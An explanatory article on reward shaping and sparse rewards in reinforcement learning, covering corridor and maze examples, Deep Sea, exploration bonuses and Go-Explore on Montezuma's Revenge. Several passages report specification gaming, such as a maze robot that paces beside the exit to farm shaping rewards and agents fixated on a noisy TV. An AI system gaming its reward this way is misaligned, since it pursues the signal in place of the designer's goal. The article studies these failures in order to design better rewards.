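# Reward shaping and unreachable terminal rewards in reinforcement learning

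## How a reward changes a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. They have to choose the rewards, and the obvious choice, a single reward for finishing the task, often fails because a program improves only from the rewards it receives, and an untrained program may never finish. Designers then add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. These extra rewards can speed up learning, but they can also give the wrong behaviour the highest total reward.

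### A robot in a maze

A robot in a maze illustrates the basic terms. At each moment the robot is in a *state*, here the square it stands on, and takes an *action*, here a move north, south, east or west. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems the rule is usually a neural network, and learning means changing the network's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities. One attempt from start to end is an *episode*, or *rollout*. In this example, an episode ends when the robot walks out of the exit or when the experimenter stops it after 1,000 moves.

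The robot's aim is a high *return*, the sum of an episode's rewards with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present move, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Murphy (2025) illustrates the effect in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to a learner that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. This small difference is the reward's only incentive to take the shorter route.

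*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, includes an exercise about a maze robot that earns +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. After some training the robot shows no improvement, and students must explain why. One likely answer is that the robot gets a return of 1 whether it wanders out after 900 moves or walks straight out in 15. Once it escapes at all, nothing in the reward favours escaping faster. The usual fix is either to set γ below 1 or to give a reward of −1 for every move, so that the return falls with each extra move.

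The +1 at the exit is a *terminal reward*, which the robot gets only when the episode ends in a given way. It is also a *sparse reward*, which is zero on almost every step. How much a sparse reward hinders learning depends on the robot's *success rate* p, the probability that one episode under its current policy earns the terminal reward. A robot that escapes nine times in ten has plenty to learn from, but one that moves at random through a large maze may have nothing and can wander for a very long time. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, called this the "plateau problem" in 1961.

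### From a return to a change in behaviour

A reward is a grade for what the learner did. Sutton and Barto point out that it doesn't indicate which action would have been correct, so the learner has to try different actions. Two families of methods use these grades to produce a new policy.

**Policy gradient methods** change the policy directly. Write θ for the policy's parameters, π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s, and J for the expected return. The learner wants to know in which direction to move θ so that J rises. J is a sum over all possible episodes, each contributing its return R times its probability. That probability is a long product: the chance of the starting state, then for each step the chance that the policy picks the action and the chance that the maze responds as it does. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms in the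 sum depend on θ. The maze's terms drop out, so the robot needs no map. What remains is

∇J = E[R ∇ log π]

where E is the average over episodes, and ∇ log π, summed over the actions of the episode, is the direction in parameter space that makes those actions more probable. In words: after each episode, push the probability of every action taken in proportion to the return that followed. A large positive return gives a large push upward, and a negative return gives a push downward. A return of zero gives no push at all.

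Updates from single episodes are noisy. Suppose the robot is at a single junction, where the exit is 19 moves away if it turns right and 20 if it turns left, and each move gives a reward of −1. The policy has one parameter, which raises the probability of turning right, and the two turns are currently equally likely. With the usual logistic rule, ∇ log π is then +0.5 for a right turn and −0.5 for a left turn. If the robot turns right, the better choice, the update is −19 × 0.5 = −9.5, which makes a right turn *less* likely. If it turns left, the update is −20 × −0.5 = +10, which makes a right turn more likely. The average update over many episodes is +0.25, which is in the correct direction, but any single episode may move the policy much too far or in the wrong direction.

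Subtracting a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected return, from each return can reduce this noise. With a baseline of −19.5, the right turn did 0.5 better than expected, so its update is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The left turn did 0.5 worse, so its update is −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25. The average update is the same as before, and in this example the noise is gone. An action's return minus the baseline is its *advantage*. Formally, the advantage of action a in state s is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and then following the policy, and V(s) is the expected return from following the policy throughout. Some learners estimate V with a second network. Others, including many that train language models, use the average return from several attempts at the same problem.

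An advantage compares returns, so it can change the policy only if the returns vary. If a hundred episodes all fail with the same return, every advantage is zero and the policy stays the same.

**Value learning** takes a less direct route. The learner keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) for each state and action, and reads its behaviour off the estimates by choosing the action with the highest one. It also makes an occasional random move, since otherwise it would never discover that a poorly rated action is good. In Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, the learner revises one estimate after every move:

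Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The move took the robot from s to s′ and earned r. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and η is a step size between 0 and 1. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one. The better-informed estimate is the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next move. The robot can therefore use one estimate to update another without waiting for the episode to end.

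Suppose every estimate starts at 0, the exit gives a reward of +1, η = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Until the robot first reaches the exit, every update leaves the estimates at 0, so they are all tied and the robot chooses its moves at random. When it first reaches the exit, the estimate for the final move rises to 0.5. No other estimate changes, because the robot made all its earlier moves when the estimates ahead of them were still 0. On the next pass along the same route, the estimate for the second-to-last move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The effect of the reward spreads back from the exit by one square per pass.

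Murphy notes that policy gradient methods provably converge for many common kinds of policy, though only to a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change improves. Q-learning can diverge when a network replaces the table of estimates. But neither method can learn from a reward the robot has never received.

### What is optimal and what is learnable

A designer therefore has to ask both which policy is optimal under a reward, meaning which has the highest expected return, and whether this learner can reach that policy from the experience it will have. A reward can make the intended policy optimal even though the learner is unable to find it, or it can lead the learner to an optimal policy that the designer did not intend. The maze shows both cases.

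Suppose the robot receives a reward of +1 at the exit, with γ = 0.99. The optimal policy is to take the shortest way out, as the designer wants. But if a randomly moving robot gets out within the time limit only once in a million episodes, and training is limited to 10,000 episodes, the chance of even one success during training is about 1 percent. In the other 99 percent of cases, the robot never receives the reward, so its policy doesn't change. The reward is therefore useless for training this robot, even though it describes the task correctly.

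So the designer adds a *shaping reward*, an extra reward F on top of the task's own reward r, and the robot learns from r + F. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the purpose as making an objective easier to learn by rewarding the agent on the way to a solution. Suppose the robot receives F after every move, and F rises from 0 in the far corner of the maze to 0.1 on the squares beside the exit. The robot now encounters differences in reward from its first few moves, and both kinds of learner can use them.

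The optimal policy has changed. A robot that paces up and down beside the exit collects nearly 0.1 per move. A constant reward c received forever has a discounted sum of c/(1 − γ), which here is 0.1/0.01 = 10, and the 1,000-move limit barely reduces it. Walking out earns a reward of 1 and ends the per-move rewards, so even a robot that knew where the exit was would do best to stay inside. Training will go smoothly and the reward curve will climb as the robot learns not to leave the maze.

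A penalty of 1 per move has the right optimum, since the quickest escape earns the best return. Whether the robot can find that optimum depends on how it learns. If a policy gradient learner never gets out, every episode has a return of exactly −1,000, so every advantage is zero and the penalty is no better than a single reward at the exit. The same penalty helps a Q-learner with a table of estimates that start at 0. The estimate for each move the robot tries falls below 0 while untried moves stay at 0, so the robot prefers untried moves and works its way through the parts of the maze it has not yet visited.

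If a reward makes the wrong policy optimal, the flaw can therefore stay hidden while the learner is too weak to find that policy. A clumsy robot in the shaped maze might leave through the exit by accident often enough to look successful. Krakovna and colleagues argue more generally that a very good algorithm may exploit a slight misspecification that a poorer one would have missed, so getting the reward right can matter more as algorithms improve.

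Sutton and Barto are wary of shaping rewards because they think a reward should communicate what the designer wants done, not how to do it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. They would rather put hints about how to do the task into the learner's initial value estimates, which later experience can overwrite. This is good advice, but they also note that a learner with limited time, computing power or information sometimes gets closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different one. For example, animals can't sense the nutritional value of most of what they eat, so they evolved a liking for certain tastes, which works fairly well but can go wrong in a new environment. One class of shaping rewards, called potential-based, provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

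### Where the word came from

The word "shaping" comes from animal training, where it named a somewhat different procedure. *The World's First Look at Shaping* (Peterson, 2001) describes how the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl in 1943 by rewarding closer and closer approximations to the swipe they wanted. The term first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 article "How to Teach Animals", which explains how to make a dog hold its head high. The trainer chooses a horizontal line on the far wall and rewards the dog whenever its head rises above it. Once the dog does this often, the trainer chooses a higher line. Skinner had apparently never tried this on a dog when he wrote the article. *LOOK* magazine then challenged him to demonstrate it, and within 20 minutes he had trained a young Dalmatian to run up a wall.

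Skinner's trainer moves the line only when the animal already succeeds often at the present height, so the success rate never falls to zero. This differs from adding a permanent bonus to the reward for the finished trick. Sutton and Barto recommend the same procedure for programs, starting with a reward that the untrained learner will get often and gradually changing it into the reward for the real task. In the maze, the designer might first reward the robot for reaching a square three moves along the route, then one six moves along, and finally only for getting out. By then the earlier rewards are gone, and the policy that is optimal under the final reward is the one the designer wanted.

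## A corridor with one reward at the far end

Skinner raised his line only once the dog was already reaching it, so he always had something to reward. Most tasks aren't set up this way. Martin (2004), in *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm*, notes that when the only positive reward comes at a goal state, the chance that an untrained policy ever reaches it can be vanishingly small. A corridor of 20 cells is simple enough that we can calculate this chance by hand and see how it affects learning.

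In each cell the learner either goes forward or stops. Stopping ends the episode with a return of 0. Going forward from the twentieth cell gives a bonus B and also ends the episode. There is no other reward and no discounting. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan et al., 2015) uses the same task, called Blind Cliffwalk, with a fall off a cliff in place of stopping.

### One success in a million

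The policy has one parameter per cell, a preference θ for going forward, and turns it into a probability π with the logistic rule. All preferences start at 0, so the learner goes forward with probability one half everywhere. The success rate is therefore

p = (1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

The expected return J is B times the product of the 20 forward probabilities. Raising the preference in one cell changes only that cell's factor, and the slope of the logistic rule is π(1 − π). So the gradient for each cell is the whole product times B times (1 − π), which at the start is

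B × 0.5 × 2⁻²⁰

With B = 1 this is only about 0.0000005, but it has the right sign in every cell, so a learner with the exact values could follow them to the end of the corridor.

In practice, a learner has to estimate the gradient from episodes. A failed episode has a return of 0, so it contributes nothing to the estimate. If the learner collects 1,000 episodes before each update, about one batch in a thousand contains a success, and the rest leave the policy unchanged. The learner needs about 727,000 episodes for an even chance of receiving the bonus at least once. A language model that fails every attempt at a maths problem also gets only zero returns.

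### Why a larger bonus does not help

Raising the bonus B does not help when every episode in a batch fails, because the average gradient over that batch is zero whatever the value of B. This is true even though the expected gradient is proportional to B, so a bonus a thousand times larger makes the expected gradient a thousand times larger.

Increasing B scales up the noise in the gradient estimate as much as the gradient itself. The update from a single episode is B/2 for each cell with probability p, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is Bp/2 and its standard deviation is almost exactly B√p/2, so the standard deviation is 1/√p = 1,024 times the mean. The learner therefore has to average about a million episodes before the noise in its estimate is as small as the gradient, for any B.

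A larger B does make the update larger when a success finally comes. To bring the expected gradient up to 1, the designer needs B of about 2.1 million, and the one successful episode then changes every preference by about a million times the step size. In this corridor the large update does no damage, because every move in a successful episode was correct. In most tasks a lucky episode also contains pointless moves and mistakes, and an update of that size makes those nearly certain to be repeated too. Practitioners often cap rewards for reasons like this. The Atari-playing programs that Schaul and colleagues used as baselines clip each reward to between −1 and 1, so a bonus of a million would count as 1.

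Another idea is to penalize stopping. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses such a chain, where the reward is −1 for stopping and 0 for finishing. The two rewards still differ by 1, so the exact gradient is the same as with B = 1. If the baseline is the batch average, every advantage in a batch of failures is still zero.

### Q-learning in the corridor

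One-step Q-learning does no better at first. As in the maze, its estimates stay at 0 until the first success, and the value then moves back one cell per success.

The successes come faster each time, because the learner no longer stops in a cell that the value has reached. If the learner breaks ties at random and otherwise chooses the better-rated move, the first success takes 2²⁰ episodes on average, the next 2¹⁹, then 2¹⁸, and so on. The total is about 2.1 million episodes, half of them before the first success.

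Storing and reusing old moves shortens the second half. Schaul and colleagues gave two Q-learners the same memory of past moves, only one of which had earned the reward. One learner replayed moves at random. The other used an oracle to pick the most useful move each time, and it learned exponentially faster. *Prioritized Sequence Experience Replay* (2019) sets the step size to 1 on this task, so a single update can make an estimate exact. Twenty updates would then be enough in the best order, which is from the last cell backwards. But no order of replay helps until the memory includes a move that earned the reward.

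Penalizing stopping solves the problem for this learner, though it did nothing for the policy gradient learner. As with the penalty per move in the maze, the value of a penalized move falls below that of the untried one, so the learner never stops twice in the same cell and gets through the corridor after at most 20 failures.

### A charge for every step

Suppose each forward move now gives a reward of −1, like the moves in the maze, and the bonus is 100. Walking the whole corridor gives a total reward of 100 − 20 = 80, and stopping at once gives 0, so the optimal policy is still to go forward in every cell.

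The value of going forward under the *initial* policy is another matter. From the last cell it is 100 − 1 = 99. From any earlier cell the learner pays 1 and then has only an even chance of continuing from the next cell, so each value is −1 plus half the value one cell further on. With m cells left to pass, this works out as

Q = −2 + (B + 1)/2^(m−1)

The second term halves with each additional cell of distance from the exit, so the value of going forward approaches −2. In the first cell, going forward is worth −1.9998, compared with 0 for stopping.

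*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the general gradient with respect to a preference as the product of how often the learner visits the state, the action's probability, and the action's advantage. In this corridor, that product is the chance of reaching the cell times Q/4.

| Cell | Chance of reaching it | Value of going forward | Gradient on the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
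| 1 | 1 | −2.00 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | −1.90 | −0.00093 |
| 14 | 1 in 8,192 | −0.42 | −0.000013 |
| 15 | 1 in 16,384 | +1.16 | +0.000018 |
| 20 | 1 in 524,288 | +99 | +0.000047 |

The gradient favours going forward only in the last six cells. The push towards stopping in cell 1 is about 10,000 times as strong as the push towards finishing in cell 20. These are exact gradients, so more data would not change them. To reverse the sign in cell 1, B + 1 must exceed 2²⁰, so the bonus must be more than 1,048,575 for a walk whose step penalties total 20.

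The gradient is correct for the agent's current behaviour, because an agent that will go forward with probability one half in every later cell lowers its expected return by setting out. But following the gradient makes the behaviour worse. One exact update with a step size of 1 lowers the probability of going forward in the first cell from 0.50 to 0.38 and cuts the success rate from 1 in 1.05 million to about 1 in 1.8 million. The learner then visits the far cells less often, so the gradients for those cells, which were the only ones that favoured going forward, shrink in proportion.

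*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives an example of the same feedback with only two states. The learner initially spends 80 percent of its time in the first state and 20 percent in the second. Learning to stay in the first state earns it an average reward of 1 per step, but it then spends less time in the second state, where it would have to learn in order to earn more. The share of time in the second state falls from 0.2 to as low as 10⁻⁷, and the average reward stays flat for a long time.

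The step penalty also hinders a Q-learner. The first forward move from cell 1 gives a reward of -1 and leads to a cell whose estimates are still 0, so the estimate for going forward drops below 0. The estimate for stopping stays at 0, so from then on the learner stops unless a random action takes it forward. If it acts at random 10 percent of the time, it goes forward from such a cell with probability 0.05, and it gets through ten of them in a row about once in 10 trillion episodes. The same penalty helped in the maze, where the learner had no way to quit without being penalized.

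### Deep Sea

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version of the corridor that researchers use to compare learning methods. A diver starts at the top left of an N × N grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right each time. A chest lies in the bottom right corner, and the diver reaches it only by going right on every step. In the benchmark version, from *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), the chest gives a reward of 1 and each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N. A diver moving uniformly at random reaches the chest with probability 2⁻ᴺ, which for N = 50 is one episode in about 1.1 quadrillion (the 2017 paper has "over a quintillion", which looks like a mistake).

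The penalties for going right add up to only a hundredth of the reward, but they can still steer a random policy away from the chest. Going right on the first move incurs a penalty of 0.01/N and gives a 2^−(N−1) chance of reaching the chest. At N = 10, the expected reward of 0.002 exceeds the penalty of 0.001. At N = 12, the expected reward is only 0.0005 and the penalty is 0.0008. From there up to the benchmark's maximum of N = 50, even the exact gradient for a random policy favours going left on the first move.

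In 2019 Osband and colleagues ran three programs on these grids for 10,000 episodes each: a policy gradient method with a learned baseline (A2C), Q-learning with a neural network and occasional random moves (DQN), and Bootstrapped DQN, a variant of DQN built for exploration. Only Bootstrapped DQN scaled well to the large grids. The 2017 paper explains that adding random moves to an otherwise greedy policy, which it calls dithering, takes on the order of 2ᴺ episodes, because the penalties steer the greedy policy away from the chest and the next decision is likely to undo each random step right. An optimistic method, which assumes the chest holds treasure until it has checked, needs at most N episodes. A randomised method needs at most about 2N if it draws one plausible set of value estimates before each episode and uses it throughout. When those estimates give the chest a high value, the diver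 heads right on every step where it knows the way. Exploration bonuses, which reward a learner for reaching unfamiliar states, are meant to produce the same persistence in larger tasks.

Later work supports this. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) found that soft Q-learning, which spreads its choices over actions according to their estimated values, failed to explore deeply on Deep Sea, while two methods that track uncertainty scaled to large grids. Methods that solve Deep Sea can still be fragile. In *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020), Bootstrapped DQN lost much of its performance on a version of the grid with added randomness, while the paper's own method stayed close to optimal.

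### Flat regions

A learner could compute the gradient exactly, without sampling, and still be stuck. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves this for a chain with four actions per state, one of which leads towards the reward. If that action has a probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient is no larger than (1/3)^(H/4) for a chain of about H states. With H = 1,000, that is below 10⁻¹¹⁹, although the optimal policy is worth at least 125 more than the current one. Many of the higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature to escape a plateau fail too. A computer would probably round all these values to zero.

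A small gradient normally means that a policy is close to a peak, but here it can equally mean that the policy almost never visits the states that matter. Kakade and Langford similarly point out that when the gradient is estimated from samples, an estimate of zero can be quite accurate about its size while giving no useful information about its direction, which the learner needs.

The trouble comes from the visits, the first factor in the gradient formula. The *natural* policy gradient, a variant that rescales the update, cancels that factor. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* shows that with exact advantages, the number of steps this variant needs to get close to the optimum doesn't depend on the number of states. In the corridor with the charge, the policy at first still learns to stop in the early cells, but it now learns at full speed to go forward in the last six. Once it has,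 going forward from cell 14 is worth 93, so the policy switches to going forward there, then in cell 13, and so on back to the entrance. This requires exact advantages, however, and a learner that samples can't know the advantage of going forward from a cell it has never reached.

Starting episodes in every cell avoids this problem. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that when the policy sets its action probabilities separately for each state and the starting states cover the whole task, the objective has no flat points except at the optimum. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, tried a version of this on the Blind Cliffwalk, starting the learner one step from the end and moving the start back as it succeeded. The number of steps a standard policy gradient method needed then grew with the square of the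 length, rather than exponentially as it had from the normal start. This works only if the designer can start the learner in any state, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible outside one.

Even starting states that cover the whole task don't guarantee fast learning. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) built a chain on which plain policy gradient takes longer than exponential time, despite exact gradients and uniformly random starts. The time needed for each main state is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed for the state two places before it. The researchers designed the chain to be hard, so it is little evidence about typical tasks.

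### What the exponential depends on

The corridor takes exponential time for a learner that explores by chance and always starts at the entrance, when one wrong move ends the attempt. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* stresses that its result concerns methods that look for a small gradient, and that older algorithms such as E³ and R-MAX, which keep track of the states they know and deliberately head for the others, solve the chain in polynomial time.

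Suppose instead that the wrong move takes the learner back one cell, or leaves it in place if it is in the first cell. If the two moves are equally likely, getting from the first cell to the second takes 2 moves on average. Each later cell takes 2 more moves than the one before it, because the learner may fall back and have to cross earlier cells again. The average total is 2 + 4 + … + 40 = 420 moves. A learner moving at random with a limit of 1,000 moves would usually reach the reward, so training could begin at once.

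However, the expected time depends heavily on how many actions lead forward and how many lead back. Kakade and Langford use a chain with two actions that lead back and one that leads forward. Each cell now takes a little more than twice as long as the previous one, and the expected time for n states is 3(2ⁿ − n − 1). For the 20 cells and the exit (n = 21), that is about 6.3 million moves. The expected time grows exponentially again whenever random actions are more likely to lead away from the goal than towards it. This is true of many real tasks, such as stacking blocks, where a random movement is more likely to unbalance the stack than to add to it.

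The starting policy also matters. A learner that moves forward with probability 0.9 gets through 20 cells about once in eight attempts. Its success rate still falls exponentially with length, to less than one in a billion over 200 cells, but a competent starting policy can keep the reward reachable in corridors much longer than those that matter in practice.

A learner might get such a start by generalising. In the corridor each cell has its own preference, so nothing learned in one cell carries over to another. Schaul and colleagues chose their representation to prevent this transfer, and Deep Sea prevents it by randomising which of the two buttons means "right" in each cell. Suppose instead that all 20 cells share a single preference. The wait for the first success is unchanged, since the learner still goes forward with probability one half in every cell. But the designer can now train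 it on a corridor of three cells, where one attempt in eight succeeds, and what it learns there applies to all 20.

With the penalty of 1 per move and the bonus of 100, the shared policy also has a tipping point. Its expected return is 100π²⁰ − (π + π² + … + π²⁰), which falls as π rises from zero and starts to increase only at π ≈ 0.79, where roughly one episode in 120 succeeds. A learner that follows the exact gradient learns to finish if its initial π is above this value and to quit if it is below.

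## Montezuma's Revenge and bonuses for exploring

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is almost as hard as the artificial corridor task. The player moves through rooms full of traps and enemies, collecting keys and treasure and opening doors. The first level has 24 rooms, and even a perfect player takes hundreds of steps between some rewards.

The first reward is a key in the starting room. To get it, the player climbs down a ladder, gets down a rope, climbs down a second ladder, jumps over a skull and climbs up a third ladder. The chance of getting the key is the product of the chances of completing each of these five stages. Salimans and Chen report that random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps. A learner moving at random would finish an 18-cell corridor about as often.

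Montezuma's Revenge became a standard test because the first successful Atari programs failed at it. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) called it perhaps the hardest game in the Atari collection and noted that most published agents averaged close to zero points. The original DQN of 2015 was one of them, although it did well on many other Atari games.

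Rare rewards may be only part of the explanation. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that even a random agent finds the key every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room every few million. DQN trained on 200 million frames, or 50 million actions at four frames each, so random play would have found the key about a hundred times. Later agents reliably reached about 2,500 points without any special method for exploring, but the rest of the level was much harder to reach.

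### Bonuses for unfamiliar screens

One remedy is to reward the agent for going somewhere new. In a task with few states, the program can count the agent's visits N to each state and add a bonus proportional to 1/√N. On Atari the state is a screen image, and hardly any image occurs twice, so nearly every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the counts with *pseudo-counts*, which also reflect how similar an image is to earlier ones.

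They used a density model, a program that assigns each image a probability based on the images it has already processed. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model learns from it and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If the model were simply counting, and the image had appeared N̂ times among n̂ images, then ρ would be N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would be (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Solving these two equations for N̂ gives

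N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

An image whose probability rises from 0.0100 to 0.0198 has a pseudo-count of 1, while one whose probability rises only to 0.0101 has a pseudo-count of 99. The bonus is 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count. It is 0.5 for a completely new image, 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.005 at 100.

With this bonus, a variant of DQN learned to get through 15 rooms within 50 million frames of training. One of the five runs consistently scored 6,600 by 100 million frames, half the length of DQN's training. Bellemare and colleagues also added the bonus to A3C, a policy gradient method, and trained it on 60 Atari games. A3C failed to score at least 50 percent better than random play on 10 games with the bonus, compared with 15 without it.

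*Random network distillation* (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, computes a bonus without a density model, using two neural networks that both take the screen as input. The target network has random parameters that never change, so its output is arbitrary but always the same for the same screen. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output on the screens the agent visits, and its error is the bonus. Networks usually make smaller errors on inputs like those they trained on, so the bonus is small in familiar places and large in new ones.

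The agent estimates its future bonuses separately from its future points. The bonus estimate includes bonuses from later games. If it stopped at "game over", the agent would have too strong a reason to avoid a risky jump towards an unexplored room, when failing only means having to play the opening again. The points estimate stops when the game ends, because otherwise the agent could gain by collecting an easy early reward, dying and starting over.

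When Burda and colleagues trained the agent on the bonus alone, it still found more than half of the rooms, and its score rose because it collected keys to get into new ones. With the bonus and the game's own reward, it averaged 8,152 points after about 2 billion frames. The same learning algorithm, PPO, averaged 2,497 without the bonus, and the average human score is 4,753. The agent occasionally finished the first level. But RND found no positive reward in Pitfall, another hard Atari game, and on Solaris it did no better than PPO alone.

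Even in Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus encourages only short-range exploration. The last room lies behind two locked doors. The level has six doors and four keys, and each key works only once, so to reach that room the agent has to leave two easier doors shut. Opening those easier doors earns points immediately, and the bonus for saving the keys was too small to make up for losing those points. The agent found the right plan only rarely, and by accident.

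Researchers are still trying to make the bonus from random network distillation a more consistent measure of novelty. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) uses several random targets instead of one, and *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) samples the target's output from a normal distribution.

### Starting closer to the reward

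Salimans and Chen kept the game's own reward and changed where episodes start, as they had on the Blind Cliffwalk. They recorded a single demonstration that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. Training began from positions near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20 percent of the agent's attempts scored as well as the demonstration had from the same point, the program moved the starting point earlier in the recording.

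After training for two weeks on 128 graphics processors, over about 50 billion frames, the agent could play from the beginning and scored 74,500. It collected diamonds that the demonstration had missed, and it used a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers hadn't known about. But it had learned to play a game in which the same actions always have the same result. When the researchers made the controls "sticky", so that each action had a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous one, the average score fell to 10,000. The method also worked much worse on some other games, including Pitfall. The researchers were able to do only one full run, so they couldn't measure how much the result varies.

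Go-Explore finds its own demonstrations. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) argues that earlier methods failed because of *detachment*, where the learner loses track of promising places it has already found, and *derailment*, where the random moves meant for exploring prevent it from getting back to them. For example, if a learner knows a 100-move route to the edge of the explored area, but each move has a 5 percent chance of going wrong and any wrong move is fatal, it will reach the edge about once in 170 attempts.

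Go-Explore separates returning from exploring. *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the method, describes a loop that starts with an archive containing only the starting state:

1. Choose a state from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it without any random moves, by loading a saved copy of the game.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new kind of state to the archive, with the actions that led to it. If a known kind turns up again by a better route, replace the old entry.

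The program decides what counts as new by shrinking each screen to a coarse image and treating screens with the same image as one *cell*. The loop produces a list of actions, which would fail once the controls became sticky. A second phase therefore trains a policy with sticky controls throughout, using a modified version of Salimans and Chen's backward starts with the best routes from ten runs as demonstrations.

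The resulting policies averaged 43,791 points. When cells were based on the agent's room, position, level and keys instead of the coarse image, the policies averaged 1,731,645 points, above the human world record of 1.2 million. A limit of 400,000 frames per game kept the score from going higher. Without the limit, one agent frequently scored more than 40 million points.

Ecoffet and colleagues used a simulated robot task to test whether returning to saved states accounts for Go-Explore's success. The robot arm earned a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. Neither PPO nor a method with a count-based bonus found this reward in a billion frames, although the count-based method used the same cells as Go-Explore and included rewards for touching the object. Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves in a fiftieth as many frames, and the final policies succeeded in 99 percent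 of trials.

| Method | What it needs besides the game | Score on Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts | A density model of the screen | 6,600 (best run) |
| RND | Two extra networks | 8,152 (sticky controls) |
| Backward starts | One demonstration and a game that can load saved states | 74,500 (10,000 with sticky controls) |
| Go-Explore | A game that can load saved states | 43,791 (sticky controls) |
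| Go-Explore with game knowledge | The same, plus the agent's room, position, level and keys | 1,731,645 (sticky controls) |

Getting a high score in Montezuma's Revenge is no longer an open problem, at least for programs that can load saved states during training. Ecoffet and colleagues also describe a version of Go-Explore that doesn't need to load saved states, because it learns a policy for returning to archived ones. Researchers still use the game to compare exploration bonuses, which need neither saved states nor a demonstration.

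### The noisy TV

Unlike backward starts and Go-Explore, an exploration bonus adds to the reward, so it is a shaping reward and can change which policy is optimal.

The best-known example is the *noisy TV*. Suppose the bonus is the agent's error in predicting the next screen, and the maze from the first section contains a television showing random static. The agent can learn to predict the walls, so the bonus there fades, but it can never learn to predict the static. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 per step makes watching the television forever worth about 2, twice the reward for getting out. The agent therefore earns more by staying inside, like the robot that paced beside the exit.

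This happens in practice too. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a research team that put a noisy television into a simulated maze to demonstrate the effect, and a programmer who ran into a version of it by accident while training an agent to play Pokémon.

Sticky controls in Montezuma's Revenge cause the same problem as a noisy television. Burda and colleagues compared RND with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen. The agent trained on prediction errors ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it couldn't predict whether one more step would take it into the next room or whether the controls would stick, so its prediction error never went away. It averaged 400 points, while the agent with no bonus averaged 2,497.

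RND is less vulnerable because the predictor only has to match the target's fixed output for the current screen, not predict what happens next. But once the RND agent had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often went on to jump back and forth over a moving skull or step in and out between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments keep earning a bonus because they are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience.

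A bonus that fades everywhere eventually leaves only the task's own reward. *Policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES) guarantees this by multiplying the bonus by a factor that shrinks to zero before training ends. Other methods keep the bonus but change its form.

### Bonuses that keep the optimal policy

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but in its original form it needs a fixed number Φ(s) for each state. A novelty bonus doesn't meet this requirement because it depends on everything the agent has visited so far. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gets around this with a method called *potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM). The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when the program subtracts them all.

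Because of discounting, a late deduction has to be larger than the bonus it cancels. Suppose an episode has three steps, γ = 0.9, and the first two steps each earn a bonus of 1. The deduction on the last step is 1/0.9² + 1/0.9 ≈ 2.35. Discounted to the start of the episode, it is worth 0.81 × 2.35 ≈ 1.9, the same as the two bonuses. From any later point in the episode, the remaining bonuses and the deduction add up to the negative of the bonuses the agent has already collected, adjusted for discounting. The agent's later actions can't change that amount, so the bonus can't make one action better than another. The proof requires only that a bonus not depend on later actions, which holds for RND and count-based bonuses.

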